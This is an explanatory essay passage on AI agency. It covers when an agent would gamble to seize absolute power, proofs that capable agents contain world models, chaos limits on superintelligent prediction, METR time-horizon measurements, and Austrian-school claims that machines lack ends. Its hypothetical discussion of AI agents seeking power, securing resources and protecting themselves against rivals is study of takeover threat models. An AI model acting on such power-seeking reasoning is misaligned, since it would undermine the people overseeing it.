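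How much an agent would risk for absolute power depends on what it already has. Suppose it can gamble on gaining that power, where success would give it an outcome worth 100 and failure would give it 0. An agent that can already reach 40 should gamble if its chance of success is more than 40%, so it will accept any risk of failure below 60%. An agent that can already reach 90 will accept only a risk below 10%, and one that is sure of 100 won't gamble. People could therefore discourage the agent from trying by improving its present prospects, as well as by making the attempt more dangerous.

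Tarsney draws a similar conclusion about the world as a whole. If future agents live among many others of comparable strength, as the most powerful people do now, none of them can hope for anything like absolute power. Seeking power would be risky and would rule out other things an agent might want, such as a quiet private life. He thinks the usefulness of power may then be little help in predicting how the agents will behave.

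But rivals also give an agent something to protect. Suppose an agent already has its lake, worth 100, but there is a 20% chance that a rival will divert the river and leave the lake worth only 40. The expected value is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 88, so securing the river would be worth 12, even though the agent has everything it wants today. An agent that can lose its power isn't all-powerful, even if no one has tried to take that power away yet.

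One agent can have power without taking it from another. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each would accept any toppings another suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and won't give way, an agent has the power to get what it wants only if the others can't stop it.

Tarsney's results apply to an agent about whose goals we know nothing. He doesn't claim that the goals of real artificial agents will be random, and we may know a good deal about those goals. Designers might give these agents goals that make seeking power unattractive, or an intrinsic aversion to seeking it, though Tarsney is unsure how hard this will be.

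### Does great ability require great knowledge?

An omnipotent agent can create a lake without knowing anything about soil. Limited agents have to work with what already exists, so their ability is harder to separate from their knowledge.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this claim in *General agents contain world models*. They consider a world with finitely many states, in which each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. The agent can see the current state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. Each goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

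The agent needn't be perfect. It has a failure rate δ, which means that for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. A *world model* is a set of estimates of the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another. Richens and colleagues prove that if *n* is more than 1, we can work out such a model from the agent's choices alone. If the true probability is *P*, the estimate is wrong by at most:

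√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, if *P* is ½ and the agent does as well as possible on goals of up to 51 steps, the error is at most 0.1. If it does so on goals of up to 5,001 steps, the error is at most 0.01. Even an agent that fails often must have an accurate model if its success rate on very long goals is not too far below the best possible.

The proof relies on which of two goals the agent pursues when it has to choose between them. Suppose that opening a valve fills a pond with probability 0.7, and that the agent will try this ten times. It must commit to one of two goals, either that the pond fills at most *r* times or that it fills more than *r* times. "More than *r*" is the better choice when *r* is 6, with a 65% chance of success, but "at most *r*" is better when *r* is 7, with a 62% chance. So the best possible agent switches to "at most *r*" when *r* reaches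 7. Someone who sees it switch there can infer that the valve works between about 65% and 74% of the time, without touching the valve.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that broke its assumptions. They trained agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent they tested failed completely at some goals. The model they recovered was still fairly accurate on average, and it improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

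The theorem doesn't cover agents that care only about what happens immediately after their next action. Such an agent doesn't need a world model. It only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely, so nobody can recover the probabilities from its choices. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan, only that its behaviour contains the information in the model. And it applies only to worlds where the agent can see everything relevant, unlike ours.

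A very capable agent can also be wrong about rare events. The agent that is perfect at goals of 51 steps could misjudge the probability of a 1-in-10,000 event by 0.002, which is 20 times the probability itself. This possible error approaches zero as the goals get longer. But even an agent that knew every probability exactly wouldn't be all-knowing, because it would know that the valve works 70% of the time without knowing whether the valve will work this afternoon.

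### Why a superintelligence wouldn't be all-knowing

Even a very intelligent agent may be unable to replace its probabilities with facts, however closely it studies the valve. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1814 that an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it would see the whole future. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, argues that no physically possible intelligence could do this, even one with as much computing power and memory as we like, because it would still be subject to the laws of physics.

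Heninger and Johnson base their argument on chaos. In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring its current state grows exponentially until a forecast is useless. They give the example of weather simulations, which after about ten days are less accurate than a guess based on the local climate.

Better instruments extend a forecast only a little. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day, and with current instruments the forecast is useless once the error is 1,024 times what it was at the start. The forecast then lasts ten days, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Instruments 1,024 times as precise would extend it to 20 days, and extending it to 30 would take instruments about a million times as precise. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in quantum physics limits how precise measurements can be, and chaos can magnify an uncertainty the size of an atom until it affects things we can see.

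A superintelligence could still predict averages in many chaotic systems, as climatologists do. In some systems, though, the averages themselves change unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson think that parts of human behaviour may be unpredictable for this reason, which would make people harder to manipulate. They are more tentative about this claim because, although single neurons can behave chaotically, nobody knows how far this affects the brain as a whole.

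There are other obstacles to complete knowledge. By Wolpert's theorem, two independent superintelligences couldn't each reliably predict the other. Richens and colleagues add that people have limited data about a complicated world, where causes are hard to tell apart.

In comments on the LessWrong forum version of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, several readers objected that an agent doesn't need perfect predictions to have a great advantage. People can't forecast the weather a month ahead, so they find ways to cope with whatever comes. A good pinball player can't predict the ball's path for long, but can keep it where the flippers control it. One reader imagined an AI system that does the work of 10 trillion very clever people, each thinking at 100 times human speed, which would be far ahead of us without being all-knowing.

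Another reader argued that chaos could even make control easier, because a tiny push can have a large effect. Others replied that the agent would have to keep watching and pushing, since its influence would soon be lost in the noise. Opponents who watched just as closely could undo its work, or use random numbers to make their behaviour unpredictable.

Chaos affects what a superintelligence would want, though it doesn't show that such an agent would be weak, and Heninger and Johnson don't claim that intelligence would be useless. An agent that can't tell whether next year will be dry has a reason to build a reservoir, watch the clouds and save some money. An all-knowing agent would do none of this for a year it knew would be wet. A superintelligence that obeys the laws of physics would therefore still have reasons to explore, gather resources and protect itself.

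Present systems are much further from the limit. The research organisation METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes, though a correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. This is only a lower bound, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR also warned that its June figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. The horizon has grown quickly, and the newest models may do considerably better. But a model that fails half its tasks of a given length is still limited, since a perfect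 agent would succeed at any possible task, however long.

### Do artificial agents have ends of their own?

Economists in Mises's tradition, known as the Austrian school, often deny that AI systems act at all, because they think a machine doesn't want anything. This differs from Mises's argument that an almighty being couldn't act because it would lack nothing.

One version of the argument is about where ends come from. Klein (2026), in *The Economics of AI*, a lecture for the Mises Institute, argues that an AI system has only "derived judgment" because it carries out tasks for an entrepreneur. Baylor University's *AI and Human Judgment*, which features Klein, draws on Mises to claim that AI can help people find efficient means but can't choose the ends. Wright (2025), in *Epistemic Scarcity*, goes further and denies that AI systems can discover means either.

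Even if every end an AI system has comes from its designers or users, it doesn't follow that the system has no ends. A woman may have got her love of sailing from her parents. She didn't choose it, and no earlier choice of hers led to it, but she still acts for an end when she launches a boat. If agents had to originate everything they want for its own sake, few people would ever act.

Klein could reply that she can question her love of sailing and give it up. Some artificial agents may lack this ability. But a perfect agent with a stable ranking never revises that ranking either, and it can still make a lake because it prefers one. Being able to revise one's ends may matter for responsibility or for running a business, without being necessary for action.

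Another version of the argument is that machines lack something they would need to have goals. In *Why Machines Will Not Replace Entrepreneurs*, Van Den Hauwe (2023) argues that machines have no will, that without one they can't be autonomous, and that without autonomy they can't pursue goals. He adds that nobody can build an artificial will, because the human will comes from a system too complex to model mathematically. That might show that engineers can't copy a human will. To show that machines can't pursue goals, he would also need to show that pursuing goals requires something like a human will.

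Mises Wire's *AI Lacks the Entrepreneurial Intelligence to Plan an Economy* argues that AI lacks this intelligence because it has no life. Entrepreneurs seek profits because wealth affects their own futures, and "to decide to improve your future, you must first have a future." Mises Wire's *Understanding the AI Revolution* compares AI systems to pocket calculators, which produce answers without agency or consciousness.

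These arguments depend on the want model, since a system that feels nothing has no unease to relieve. The ranking model only requires the system to choose an option because it ranks higher. The system doesn't have to feel anything or stand to gain from the result.

This account of action need not include thermostats, though a critic may worry that it does because a thermostat also seems to prefer a warm room to a cold one. A thermostat only switches on the heating when the temperature falls, and if the radiator is broken, it goes on sending the same signal. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that must either repair a faulty machine or find an engineer and report the fault. A capable robot tries the repair if it is likely to work and otherwise looks for an engineer. Someone else gave the robot its goal, but unlike a thermostat or a pocket calculator, it compares two ways of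 achieving that goal and takes the better one.

Other philosophers and computer scientists accept that artificial agents can act. Striano, in *Can artificial agents act?*, argues that purposeful behaviour is enough for agency if we define it carefully. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, define agency as the capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents, and treat it as a matter of degree. Treating agency as a matter of degree seems better than a yes or no for present systems, which may pursue a goal steadily through one task and lose track of it in another.

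The Austrian claim about business is partly a claim about what machines can do, so evidence could refute it. *Inhuman Entrepreneurial Judgment and the Entrepreneur of the Gaps* (2026) contends that the denial of entrepreneurial judgment to AI is already failing by any testable standard. An Austrian could still insist that only people bear the losses when a business fails. That is an important difference between an entrepreneur and a machine, but it doesn't show that machines can't act, since an employee who doesn't bear the losses still acts.

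It would also be a mistake to find the Austrian view reassuring, because the agent that wanted an excavator didn't need to feel that anything was missing. It only had to prefer a lake to a pond and be unable to dig the lake without an excavator.
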